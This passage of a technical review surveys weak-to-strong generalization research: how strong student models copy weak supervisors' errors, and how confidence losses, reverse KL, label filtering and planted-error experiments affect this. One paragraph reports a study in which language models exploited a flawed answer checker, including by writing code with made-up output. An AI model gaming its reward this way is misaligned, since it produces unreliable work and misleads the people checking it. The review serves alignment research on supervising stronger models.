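A student could in principle reach an error of about 0.01 if its supervisor's error is 0.10, but its error must be at least 0.65 if the supervisor's is 0.9. PGR can come arbitrarily close to 1 when the supervisor is good, but a student can't become good by learning from a supervisor that is barely better than nothing. A chain of students, as in bootstrapping, has the same limitation, though the bound loosens to $\frac{1}{4}L_W^2$.

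The limit holds for any stopping time and any features, including pretrained ones, if the weights that combine the features start at zero. It doesn't cover a student that starts with a pretrained output layer, because that student may already be better than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues started their students from pretrained weights, including in the output layer, so the limit doesn't apply to their experiments.

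### Comparing the theory with the measured curves

In simulations by Medvedev and colleagues, students with 16,384 features learned from supervisors with 16 to 256. During training, the student's error fell well below the supervisor's and then rose back to the supervisor's level. Burns and colleagues measured a similar pattern when the gap between student and supervisor was large, with accuracy rising and then falling.

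The experiments only partly match the theory. In the theory, the student always ends up at the supervisor's level, but most of the real students were still ahead of their supervisors when training ended. That may just be because the runs were short.

The theory is harder to reconcile with experiments on the effect of the size gap between supervisor and student. In the theory, a larger supervisor makes the late decline in PGR larger, because the best PGR approaches 1 while the final PGR is always zero. Burns and colleagues saw the decline mainly when the supervisor was much smaller than the student, and saw little of it when the two were close in size. The theory assumes an infinitely large student, so it may not apply to pairs of similar size. But it also doesn't explain why a large gap would make the decline start as early as the first epoch.

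*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows that accuracy can also rise and fall through a different mechanism. The inputs contain easy patterns, hard patterns or both, along with noise. The supervisor, a linear network, can't use the hard patterns, so it guesses on inputs without easy ones. It labels inputs with both patterns correctly, and the student, a small nonlinear network, can learn the hard patterns from these.

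Oh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the student reaches a point early in training where it correctly answers every training example, including those with wrong labels, and nearly all new examples. In a simulation with 20,000 examples, the student reached almost perfect accuracy, although its supervisor was only 85.1% accurate. With further training, it fitted more of the wrong labels and its test accuracy fell.

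They observed this decline but did not prove that it must happen. Their explanation is that once the student has learned the patterns, examples with correct labels hardly change its weights. The wrong labels then dominate training, and the student starts to unlearn the hard patterns.

In this account, the errors a student makes late in training may differ from its supervisor's. In the simulation, 30% of inputs had only hard patterns, and the supervisor got about half of those wrong. If the student forgot the hard patterns completely and guessed on those inputs independently of the supervisor, it would be about as accurate as the supervisor but would repeat only about half of its errors. In the random-feature theory, by contrast, the student ends up copying the supervisor exactly. So a drop in a student's accuracy to its supervisor's level doesn't show that it makes the same mistakes. Oh and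 colleagues also saw some students end up less accurate than their supervisors, which copying alone can't explain.

The two theories also differ on whether early stopping is necessary. It is necessary in the random-feature theory because the student trains on unlimited data and would otherwise become a copy of its supervisor. Oh and colleagues found that with a moderate amount of data (2,000 examples in the simulation), a student could fit all the wrong labels and still beat its supervisor. With only 75 examples, the student also fitted all the wrong labels but did no better than its supervisor.

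An experiment on altered images of handwritten digits gave a similar pattern. With 500 examples, students trained for 300 epochs did 1.4 points worse than their supervisors. They did 2.4 points better with 1,000 examples, but only 0.7 points better with 2,500. Results varied by 1 to 4 points between repeated runs, so the drop from 2.4 to 0.7 is weak evidence.

### Evidence from newer language models

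Work on newer language models mostly compares students after training, which reveals little about when errors appear. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, trained Llama 3 70B on answers to grade-school math problems from Llama 3 8B Instruct. PGR was only 7%, which they attribute to overfitting on wrong answers. It rose to 99% when they kept only answers the supervisor gave consistently. This is good evidence that the choice of training answers matters, but the discarded answers may have hurt the student from the start, not just late in training.

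Long training doesn't always ruin a student. Wen and colleagues' AI agents found a method that trains the student for two epochs on the half of the data where the supervisor is most confident, then for three epochs on all of the data at half the learning rate. It reached a PGR of 0.68, compared with 0.23 for the best human-tuned method. However, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the true PGR each time, so they could indirectly use correct labels to choose a training schedule. This gave them some of the advantage of ground-truth early stopping.

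Stopping based on held-out imitation scores can also end training too early. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) studies language-model agents that learn from a teacher's demonstrations, a different setting from weak-to-strong training. In 10 of 11 runs, the loss on held-out demonstrations was lowest after the first epoch, but the agents always performed best on tasks in the third epoch or later. Loss depends on the probabilities a model assigns as well as on its choices, so it can get worse while the choices improve. Burns and colleagues used agreement between verdicts to decide when to stop their language-task runs, and a rule based on loss might have picked different checkpoints.

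## Confidence losses and selective use of weak labels

Early stopping ends training on all examples at once, whether their weak labels are right or wrong. Changing the training objective or the set of labels can treat examples differently. The best-known change is the auxiliary confidence loss that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, which shifts part of the training target from the supervisor's answer to the student's own. They also measured its effect on copied errors, but for nearly all the alternatives, researchers have measured only accuracy or a similar overall score.

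### How the auxiliary confidence loss works

Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes the cross-entropy between the student's probabilities and the weak labels. Let $f(x)$ be the student's probability that an answer is correct and $f_w(x)$ the supervisor's. The confidence loss adds a second target, $\hat f_t(x)$, which is the student's own prediction rounded to 1 if it lies above a threshold $t$ and to 0 otherwise:

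$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f(x), f_w(x)) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f(x), \hat f_t(x))$$

This loss equals cross-entropy to a single mixed target, $(1-\alpha) f_w(x) + \alpha \hat f_t(x)$. Burns and colleagues raised $\alpha$ steadily from zero over the first 20% of training, to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The warm-up presumably matters because the student's own predictions are poor targets before it has learned what the task is.

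Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 0.7 probability of being correct and the student gives it 0.2. If the threshold is near 0.5, the student's prediction rounds to 0. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the new target is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so training raises the student's probability but leaves it below the threshold. At $\alpha = 0.75$, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175, so training lowers the student's probability slightly, moving it further from the supervisor's.

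More generally, a weak label can pull this student across 0.5 only if $(1-\alpha) f_w(x) > 0.5$. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the supervisor's probability has to be above 0.67. Once $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, no probability is high enough, so a weak label can't reverse the student's prediction on the example it labels, although what the student learns from other examples still can. This happens at the end of the warm-up for most students, and about 13% of the way through training for the largest. The supervisor therefore has most of its influence early, and the loss then tends to reinforce the student's existing predictions.

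The threshold adds information about how many answers are correct. Burns and colleagues reset it for every batch so that exactly half of the student's predictions lie above it. If the student calls too many answers correct, the threshold rises, and the least certain of those answers get a rounded prediction of 0. This helps when half of the answers really are correct, as they were here because the experimenters had balanced the classes. Someone with an unbalanced task would have to estimate the share of correct answers. Burns and colleagues suggest using the supervisor's predictions for this, but if the supervisor calls too many answers correct, the estimate will be too high. Balancing the student's predictions with the threshold had little effect for most model pairs and datasets, but it made a significant difference for a few.

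### Results on the language tasks

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR across the 22 language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues had tuned the method on smaller models and eight of the datasets, so this figure isn't the result of tuning on the largest model.

Agreement between student and supervisor fell significantly, mainly because the student repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues didn't subtract the errors that the strong ceiling shares with the supervisor. But as PGR rose, the number of errors the student made beyond the ceiling's total fell from about 75% to about 20% of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. A drop in errors that the ceiling also makes can't explain this.

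The loss also reduced the decline in accuracy late in training. Early stopping with ground-truth labels beat early stopping with weak labels by about 15 points of PGR without the loss, and by about 5 with it.

The confidence loss helped only when there was a large gap between the supervisor and the student, and smaller students did slightly worse with it. It also helped little, or did harm, on datasets where larger models do worse even when trained on correct labels. Other methods gave the best results in chess and reward modeling. The balanced threshold isn't practical for tasks with many possible answers, such as choosing a chess move.

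EleutherAI tested the confidence loss on its own pair of models, which are much closer in size. It set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and used the median of the last 32 predictions as the threshold. The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but two one-sided tests of the average effect gave only weak evidence of improvement (p = 0.135 and 0.079). The count alone is stronger evidence, since a method equally likely to help or hurt on each dataset would help on 16 or more only about 1% of the time. Most likely, performance improved slightly on many datasets and fell by more on a few. EleutherAI points out that the 2023 results also show little effect for models this close in size. EleutherAI's AUC scores don't show whether the strong model copied fewer of the weak model's errors.

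EleutherAI also tried leaving the student's prediction unrounded, which turns the added term into a penalty on the student's uncertainty, and training only on examples where the student was still unsure. Neither variant was convincingly better than ordinary cross-entropy.

### When the student is confidently wrong

The calculation with 0.7 and 0.2 gives the same result if the supervisor is right and the student is wrong. The confidence loss preserves the student's prediction in both cases, so it reinforces the student's confident mistakes as well as its corrections of the supervisor's errors.

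Whether this helps depends on how often the student is right when it disagrees with the supervisor. Suppose they disagree on 20 of 100 two-class examples when the warm-up ends. If the student is right on 14 of them, keeping its predictions preserves 14 corrections and 6 new errors, so its accuracy stays 8 points above the supervisor's. If it is right on only 8, keeping its predictions preserves 8 corrections and 12 new errors, so its accuracy stays 4 points below the supervisor's.

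The negative PGR that Lang and colleagues found on BoolQ came from this loss. With ordinary fine-tuning, the student reached 65.9% accuracy, one percentage point above its GPT-2 supervisor. With the confidence loss, it reached only 62.2%, adding 2.7 more new errors per 100 examples than it corrected from the supervisor. The ordinary student was barely more accurate than the supervisor, which suggests that its own predictions were not a good training target. With a better supervisor, at 78.9%, the confidence loss raised the student's accuracy on the same dataset from 80.9% to 82.5%.

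On SciQ's science questions, where GPT-2 was also the supervisor, the confidence loss raised student accuracy from 77.9% to 82.2%. Lang and colleagues report only accuracy and PGR, but accuracy sets an upper limit on copying because a student can't copy more errors than it makes. The supervisor missed 35.3% of the questions and the students missed 22.1% and 17.8%, so the copied-error rate was at most 63% with ordinary training and at most 50% with the confidence loss.

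### Reverse KL and lower entropy

Other researchers have kept the weak label as the only target and changed how the loss measures the student's distance from it. Ordinary cross-entropy is equivalent to minimizing the forward KL divergence, which compares the supervisor's probability $w$ with the student's $p$:

$$w \log\frac{w}{p} + (1-w)\log\frac{1-w}{1-p}$$

Reverse KL swaps $w$ and $p$. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* because forward KL makes the student match the supervisor's whole distribution, including low-probability answers that may be noise. Reverse KL lets the student concentrate on the answers the supervisor is confident about. They also tested reverse cross-entropy, which is reverse KL plus the student's entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty and is highest at a probability of 0.5, so minimizing this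 loss also makes the student more confident.

That argument is about distributions with several peaks, but most weak-to-strong tasks have only two classes. There, the losses differ mainly in how hard they push a student that already disagrees with the supervisor. The push on the student's log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, is $w - p$ for forward KL. For reverse KL it is $p(1-p)$ times the supervisor's log-odds minus the student's, and for reverse cross-entropy it is $p(1-p)$ times the supervisor's log-odds alone. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the student is very confident.

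The table gives the push toward a weak label of 0.7 from two starting points, with the threshold of the confidence loss at 0.5.

| Loss | Student at 0.20 | Student at 0.02 | Probability at which the push ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Reverse KL | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| Reverse cross-entropy | 0.14 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Confidence loss, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
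| Confidence loss, $\alpha = 0.75$ | −0.025 | 0.16 | 0.175 |

Both reverse losses penalize a student only lightly for confidently disagreeing with the supervisor, but with enough training they would still move it to the supervisor's answer, and reverse cross-entropy would even make it certain of that answer. Only the confidence loss has a minimum where the student keeps its own answer. In a short training run, all three losses may therefore reduce copying, but the reverse losses do so by slowing it.

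Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on preference data for harmlessness and helpfulness, using 4,000 weak labels and one pass through the data. Reverse KL beat forward KL in all 12 combinations of models and data, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10. They also tested three pairs of Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on harmlessness. The gains in these tests were 0.1 to 0.2 points for reverse KL and 0.2 to 0.7 points for reverse cross-entropy.

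Forward KL and ordinary cross-entropy differ only by a constant, so they should train identical students, yet their reported Qwen accuracies differ by up to 0.3 points. The reverse KL gains on Qwen are within that noise, and the reverse cross-entropy gains are only partly outside it.

The losses differed more when Yao and colleagues swapped the supervisor's probabilities on part of the training data. With 30% of the labels swapped, GPT-2 Medium reached 90.0% with reverse KL and 81.7% with forward KL. With 50% swapped, the results were erratic for every loss, ranging from 27% to 60%, and reverse KL sometimes did worse than forward KL. They ran each setting once. The test shows resistance to added noise, which is easier to achieve than resistance to a supervisor's systematic errors.

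Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, give a theoretical reason to prefer confident students. Write $y$ for the correct label, $w$ for the supervisor's prediction, $s$ for the student's, $H$ for entropy and RCE for reverse cross-entropy. They prove that, on average,

$$\text{CE}(y, s) \le \text{CE}(y, w) - \text{RCE}(w, s) + H(s) + \epsilon$$

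Lower student entropy reduces the right-hand side if the other terms stay fixed. But a student can't change its entropy without changing its predictions, which also affect those terms. Confident disagreement with the supervisor reduces the right-hand side even when the student is wrong, and in that case the residual $\epsilon$ has to be large enough to cancel the reduction. So the result doesn't guarantee that making a student more confident will make it more accurate.

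Xu and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 and Qwen models support this. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, the confidence loss did better in all six model pairs on helpfulness data, by up to 1.7 points, but worse in five of six on harmlessness data. Reverse cross-entropy also did better in all six pairs on helpfulness and worse in five of six on harmlessness, including all three Qwen pairs, whereas Yao and colleagues had found that it did better on harmlessness with newer Qwen models. The comparison favored the confidence loss, because its figures are the best of six settings. Xu and colleagues apparently picked them by test accuracy, since they split the data only into supervisor, student and test sets.

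Results were better with a mixture that uses reverse cross-entropy for the least confident weak labels and ordinary cross-entropy for the rest. The mixture beat ordinary cross-entropy in all 12 comparisons, by 0.03 to 3.2 points, though these figures also come from the best of several settings.

They also showed that students trained with reverse cross-entropy still reached high accuracy when they shrank every weak label toward 0.5, so that 0.7 became 0.5002, while ordinary cross-entropy failed. Reverse cross-entropy works here because its minimum depends only on which side of 0.5 the label is on. But shrinking the labels doesn't turn any right answer into a wrong one, so the test has no bearing on copied errors, which neither group counted.

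### Dropping doubtful labels

An alternative is to discard the weak labels most likely to be wrong. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. The supervisor's confidence predicted its accuracy well, but filtering helped only when the labels were very poor, around 60% accurate. It no longer helped once they were 70% to 80% accurate, both on the language tasks and in chess.

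In experiments on mathematics problems, Shi and colleagues sampled ten worked solutions per question from the supervisor and kept a question only if a large enough share of the solutions gave the same final answer. A stricter threshold made the remaining labels more accurate, but past a certain point the student got worse. A likely reason is that the remaining questions were easier and covered a different mix of topics. Their average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and counting and probability shrank from 10.8% of the questions to 4.3%.

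The damage is clearest in their test of Deepseek models on 5,000 competition problems. The student solved 20.0% when the threshold was 30%, 17.6% at 40% and 16.8% at 50%. Stricter filtering also leaves fewer training examples, so the loss of hard examples may not fully explain the drop. Burns and colleagues separated the two effects by training models on correct labels only, holding the number of examples fixed and varying how hard the examples could be. Accuracy generally rose as they allowed harder examples, but small models got worse once the examples were too hard for them. Hard examples therefore help a strong student even when the number of examples stays the same, and most of the examples a weak supervisor is unsure about are hard.

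Shi and colleagues had the newly trained student answer the questions they had discarded, which recovered some of the hard ones. They added its consistent answers to the filtered data and trained a fresh copy of the strong model on the combined set. For the Deepseek student with the 50% threshold, this raised accuracy from 16.8% to between 18.4% and 20.5%. On grade-school problems, where filtering had already brought Llama 3 70B close to its ceiling, relabeling raised accuracy from 80.3% to 81.5%.

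The second round of filtering was necessary. Adding all of the Llama student's answers without checking their consistency didn't improve accuracy at any of four thresholds and lowered it by up to 1.2 points. A student trained on its own answers also learns from its mistakes, as with the confidence loss.

The best threshold ranged from 30% for Deepseek on competition problems to 70% for Llama 3 on grade-school ones, and a user without correct labels would have trouble finding it. Shi and colleagues measured accuracy and PGR but didn't check whether the remaining wrong answers matched the supervisor's.

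EleutherAI filtered the weak labels using the student's knowledge instead of the supervisor's confidence. It trained simple classifiers on the strong model's internal activations to predict the weak labels, then dropped the roughly 10% of examples where classifier and label disagreed most. The reasoning was that a label is probably wrong if it doesn't fit how the strong model groups examples. Students trained on the remaining examples did worse than students trained on the full set. Replacing the weak labels with the classifiers' predictions also worked poorly on many datasets.

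### Using weak labels only where the student doesn't know

Lang and colleagues (2025) keep every question but choose which label to use for each one. They train the strong model to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly. If the estimate is above 0.8, the model trains on its own answer; otherwise, it trains on the weak label. The confidence loss, by contrast, gives the weak label the same weight on every example.

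They also move each remaining weak label slightly toward the labels of similar questions in the batch. The new label is 90% the original label and 10% a weighted average of those other labels, so a weak label of 0.7 becomes 0.64 when the average is 0.1.

The table gives test accuracy in percent for the main methods, with Qwen-14B as the student and GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor.

| | SciQ, GPT-2 | BoolQ, GPT-2 | CosmosQA, GPT-2 | SciQ, Qwen | BoolQ, Qwen | CosmosQA, Qwen |
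|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 64.7 | 64.9 | 67.2 | 83.8 | 78.9 | 79.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.9 | 65.9 | 72.0 | 88.1 | 80.9 | 81.4 |
| Confidence loss | 82.2 | 62.2 | 73.4 | 89.5 | 82.5 | 81.3 |
| Reverse KL | 78.5 | 66.3 | 74.1 | 88.6 | 82.6 | 82.5 |
| Selective supervision | 83.3 | 68.6 | 75.1 | 90.6 | 83.4 | 83.9 |
| Strong ceiling | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 |

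Selective supervision was best in every column, including the BoolQ case where the confidence loss failed. Reverse KL gave small gains throughout, which supports it more strongly than the Qwen2.5 results do. The confidence loss was the least consistent of the three methods.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because selective supervision also uses some correct labels. Lang and colleagues used ARC, another set of science questions with known answers, to train the strong model to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. In one control, the strong model had this training but still learned from all the weak labels. With the Qwen supervisor, the control achieved about three quarters of the method's gain over ordinary fine-tuning on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and a third on CosmosQA. So a good part of the improvement seems to come from the extra training, and the rest from selecting labels.

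The method also works only if the student's estimate of what it knows carries over to new tasks. Lang and colleagues measured how often the estimate ranks a question the student can answer above one it can't, where guessing would score 50%. After training on ARC, the estimate scored 89% on SciQ and 79% on BoolQ, but only 48% on grade-school math. On math problems, the estimate would be no better than guessing at identifying the student's correct answers, so the student would train on many wrong ones. Lang and colleagues didn't measure copied errors, so the split between corrected supervisor errors and new student errors is unknown here too.

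EleutherAI tested a simpler way of using the student's answers. It had the trained student relabel its whole training set, trained a fresh copy of the student on the new labels, and repeated the process once. Performance didn't consistently improve. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything these models know about the tasks, but adds that its negative results may not hold for larger models.

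### Regularizers that made no difference

Regularization limits how closely a model can fit its training labels, so it might be expected to reduce copying. Burns and colleagues tried several standard forms without success:

- stronger weight decay, which keeps the model's weights small
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training
- LoRA, which restricts fine-tuning to a small set of possible weight changes, at several sizes
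- generalized cross-entropy, a loss designed for noisy labels
- averaging the model's weights over the course of training
- training a new output layer first and the rest of the model afterward
- a penalty for answering a question and its paraphrase differently

These experiments were preliminary, and Burns and colleagues write that better tuning might change the results. They suggest that regularization may matter more for students that can fit the weak labels well, since their own students fit them rather poorly. Another likely reason for the results is that general limits on fitting make both the supervisor's correct answers and its errors harder to learn. Losses for noisy labels work best when mistakes are random, but a weak model's mistakes depend on the question.

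Burns and colleagues report only that these methods brought no improvement, and don't say how many errors the students copied. They did look at imitation when they added random noise to the weak labels. The students reproduced the supervisor's labels less well, especially early in training, but did not end up more accurate.

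## Errors planted by the experimenter

Adding random noise to weak labels changes both how many labels are wrong and which ones. To separate the two effects, experimenters can start from the correct answers and choose which labels to make wrong, keeping the error rate fixed and changing only where the errors fall. If students trained on two such sets differ in accuracy by more than repeated runs do, the location of the errors must explain the difference.

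In theory, the location of the supervisor's errors can matter a great deal. Li and Cai consider a student that learns only the part of a function it can represent. They prove that, for a given size of supervisor error, the student's squared error can lie anywhere between that of a student trained on correct labels and that amount plus the supervisor's entire error. In one of their constructions, two groups of supervisors both have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other.

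### Linear probes that can copy exactly

Burns and colleagues first planted errors in a simple setting they could control completely. They ran the SciQ science questions through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and stored its internal activations, a long list of numbers (features) for each question. They then trained linear probes on these features to serve as supervisors and students. The supervisor could use only the first $k$ features and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra features. The supervisors trained on 10,000 questions and labeled the other 13,000 for the students.

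The students barely improved on their supervisors. Their agreement with the supervisors was well above the supervisors' accuracy, so they copied many more errors than they added. Agreement still fell short of 100%, probably because the students had limited data and a light penalty on large weights.

Burns and colleagues then replaced each supervisor with random flips of the correct labels, at the same accuracy. These students became much more accurate than their labels. Nothing about a question predicts whether a random flip has hit it, so if labels are right with probability $a$ above one half, the correct answer is always the best guess at the label. A student with accuracy $s$ whose errors are unrelated to the flips agrees with such labels only at the chance rate, $g = as + (1-a)(1-s)$, and therefore

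$$g - a = -(2a-1)(1-s)$$

The student's agreement with the labels stays below the labels' accuracy unless the student is perfect. With 70% accurate labels and a 90% accurate student, agreement is 66%. In every 100 questions, 30 have wrong labels. The student repeats 3 of these, no more than its own error rate would produce by chance, and gets 7 of the correctly labeled questions wrong.

In the third test, Burns and colleagues combined the two by randomly flipping some of the labels from a probe with 300 features. The students were about as accurate as the probe had been before the flips. They apparently averaged out the random flips but kept the probe's own errors, or at least made about as many.

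This result makes a positive PGR harder to interpret. Suppose an underlying supervisor is 80% accurate and the experimenter flips 20% of its labels at random. The labels are then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% accurate. A student that reproduces the underlying supervisor exactly, including all of its misconceptions, is 12 points more accurate than the labels, which is a PGR of 55% if the ceiling is 90%. Its copied-error rate is only 50%, because half of the wrong labels are random flips that it doesn't reproduce.

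### Same error rate, different mistakes

Linear probes on shared features make copying unusually easy. Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned whole models on several of the language tasks, using five sets of labels with planted errors, each with the same error rate as a real weak supervisor. The right-hand column is an interpretation of what each set tests.

| Which labels they flipped | What the student has to deal with |
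|---|---|
| Random examples | Errors that no rule predicts |
| The longest prompts | Errors that follow a simple visible rule |
| The shortest prompts | The same, at the other end of the scale |
| Examples on which the strong ceiling is least confident | Errors where the student has little knowledge of its own to set against the label |
| Examples that the strong ceiling gets right most confidently | Errors that contradict what the strong model knows best |

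PGR varied widely between these sets, even though they had the same number of wrong labels. A supervisor's error rate is therefore a poor predictor of what its student will learn.

Burns and colleagues also plotted agreement over the course of training, whereas their main results give it only for finished students. With ordinary weak labels, the student often generalized well at first and then began to learn the supervisor's errors. The confidence loss reduced this. The plots are evidence that errors appearing late in training are partly copied, and they are more direct evidence than the comparison of stopping rules, though they cover only three datasets.

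Students learned the longest-prompt errors much faster. Any language model can presumably distinguish long prompts from short ones, and all the labels above the cutoff were wrong, so there were no correct labels on long prompts that might have slowed this learning. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout, learning the correct answers but not the errors.

Under random flips, held-out weak labels can be used to pick the right checkpoint for early stopping. The formula for $g$ implies that agreement with these labels rises by $2a-1$ points for every point of accuracy, so agreement and accuracy peak together. This method fails when the errors follow a rule that the student can learn, so testing it only on random noise will overstate how well it works.

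How fast a student learns a rule probably also depends on how prominent the relevant feature is to the model. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to grade-school math problems, one right and one wrong, and added an irrelevant feature to one of the two at random. They tested methods that find the right solution without labels for the task itself. When a professor in the prompt endorsed one answer, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. They didn't test weak-to-strong fine-tuning, but they point out that its confidence losses resemble some of the methods they tested.

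### The weak label in the prompt

Burns and colleagues made imitation as easy as possible by adding a sentence to every prompt. In it, a speaker gives the weak label as an opinion and asks what the model thinks. The supervisor still makes the same errors on the same examples. The change only makes the weak label easier to predict, because the student can now read it in the prompt.

Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The confidence loss still helped noticeably on several tasks, but results varied so much (± 0.108) that its average is hard to distinguish from zero.

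The confidence loss probably fails because the student has already learned to repeat the opinion in the prompt by the time the loss gives more weight to the student's own predictions. Those predictions then match the weak labels, so the loss reinforces the copying.

This is the clearest evidence that students correct errors partly because the errors are hard to imitate. When the supervisor's answer was written into the question, the student lost nearly all of its advantage, although its knowledge of the task had not changed. The test is extreme, since no real supervisor writes its answer into the question. But a model that can predict its human supervisors' answers has much the same information internally.

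### Which wrong answer, and whose mistakes

In tasks with more than two options, experimenters can also choose which wrong answer to plant. Khan and Misri (2026) did this in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, using a small model (about 395 million parameters) that sorts messages, for example by the department that should handle them. A larger language model had written the small model's 2,818 training examples, so this is not weak-to-strong training. With the original labels, the small model scored 86.9% on 1,065 test items.

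| Share of labels replaced | Replacement | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Random wrong option | −0.2 |
| 20% | Random wrong option | −3.4 |
| 40% | Random wrong option | −8.7 |
| 20% | The option most often confused with the correct one | −7.4 |

At the same error rate, confusable wrong answers did about twice as much damage as random ones. Each noisy figure comes from a single run, but four runs on the original labels differed by only 0.1 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 4-point gap. The design may exaggerate the gap, because Khan and Misri used the test items to find which options the model confuses. They also assigned all the wrong labels for each class to one plausible option. They did not test a fixed but implausible option, so the effect of using a single option can't be separated from the effect of its plausibility.

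Even here, about 80% of the labels for each correct option remain right, so the errors should average out with unlimited data, though this seems to take more data when the errors are concentrated. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) offers the explanation that random errors push training in many directions and largely cancel, while systematic errors all push the same way. In its test, a classifier's accuracy collapsed under systematic mislabeling but not under unstructured noise.

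Random errors sometimes do more harm than model-generated ones, though. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Llama models prompted with many labeled examples did substantially better when the labels were model-generated than when they were randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. The suggested reason is that the generated labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. A prompt also holds far fewer examples than a training set, so random errors are less likely to average out.

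*SIMIT* (2026) points to the opposite risk in training, where label errors that coincide with the model's existing mistakes reinforce them. Both can be true, because such labels don't obscure what the task is, but they also don't correct the model's mistakes.

Planted errors can do more damage when the model trains on rewards for its own answers. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two language models on arithmetic using a program that checks each answer, and built mistakes into the checker. Moderate random mistakes only slowed training. When the checker also accepted wrong answers close to the right one, the models learned to exploit this until, by about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer and progress stalled. When it accepted anything containing the word "python", the models began writing code with made-up output, and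 their accuracy fell almost to zero. The experimenter can't fix the error rate in advance here, because it depends on the model's behavior. With a fixed set of weak labels, the student can learn the errors but can't make them more common.

### Errors on hard examples without wrong labels

Weak supervisors tend to fail on hard examples, and students often fail on the same ones. The students may be copying the supervisors' errors, or they may have lacked useful labels at that difficulty. Burns and colleagues tested the second possibility by training students only on easy examples with correct labels, so there were no errors to copy.

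The chess experiments used Elo ratings, which measure how hard human players find each puzzle. The models trained on puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1300, usually 50,000 of them, and were tested on puzzles of all levels. On the test set as a whole, the fine-tuned models beat the same pretrained models without fine-tuning. The improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher. But on puzzles rated 2000 and above, the fine-tuned models did no better than those without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

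So a student can fail on the hardest examples without having seen a wrong label. The difficulty ratings are imperfect, because they cover a puzzle's whole sequence of moves while the models had to find only the first, and because puzzles that are easy for people can be hard for a model. This makes the division between easy and hard puzzles less exact but doesn't affect the main point.

The strong ceiling is less suitable as a baseline for imitation because it trains on correct labels at every difficulty, while a student with a weak supervisor gets reliable labels mainly on easy examples. If the student misses a hard example that the ceiling gets right, the cause may be the wrong label or only the absence of a correct one. A better control would be the strong model trained only on the examples the supervisor labels correctly. Any errors the student makes beyond those of this control would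 then come from the wrong labels.

Leaving hard examples out of training seems to matter less on the language tasks than on the hardest chess puzzles, since large models trained only on easy examples often did well. In a preliminary test, Burns and colleagues had GPT-4 judge which of two questions was easier, then trained students on the easiest 30% or 50%. Accuracy rose more steeply with student size than under weak supervision. But GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, even when the extra context may have made them easier for small models. If the ratings were noisy, some hard questions ended up in the easy set, which would make the results look better.

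### Supervisors with a planted bias

An experimenter can also give the supervisor misleading training data so that it makes its own mistakes, instead of flipping labels by hand. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei) does this with image classifiers. In Waterbirds, one of its datasets, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. A classifier that relies on the background can do well overall, but it will fail on the minority of birds shown against the other background.

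They varied the minority's share separately in the supervisor's training data ($m_w$) and in the student's ($m_s$). In their theory, a linear model with plentiful weak labels, the student's gain on a test set with minority share $m_t$ has a simple form if the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways. It is proportional to

$$k + D\left[(m_t - m_w)^2 - (m_s - m_w)^2\right]$$

Here $k$ is the number of group-related features in the supervisor's representation, and $D$ measures how far apart the groups lie in those features. The first term comes from noise that the student filters out. The bracket compares how far the test data and the student's data depart from the mix of groups that the supervisor trained on. If the minority group makes up 40% of the supervisor's training data, 10% of the student's, and 50% of the test data, the bracket is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08. The student then does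 worse than its supervisor whenever $D$ exceeds $12.5k$, no matter how many weak labels it has.

The experiments covered four image datasets and up to ten pairs of pretrained models, with only the final layer trained. When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, adding minority examples to the student's unlabeled data increased the student's gain over the supervisor. When the supervisor had learned from the original, heavily skewed data, the student still beat it if the student's data were equally skewed. But making the student's data more balanced, an obvious remedy for a biased supervisor, reduced the gain, probably because the supervisor mislabels minority examples most often, so adding them gives the student a larger share of wrong labels.

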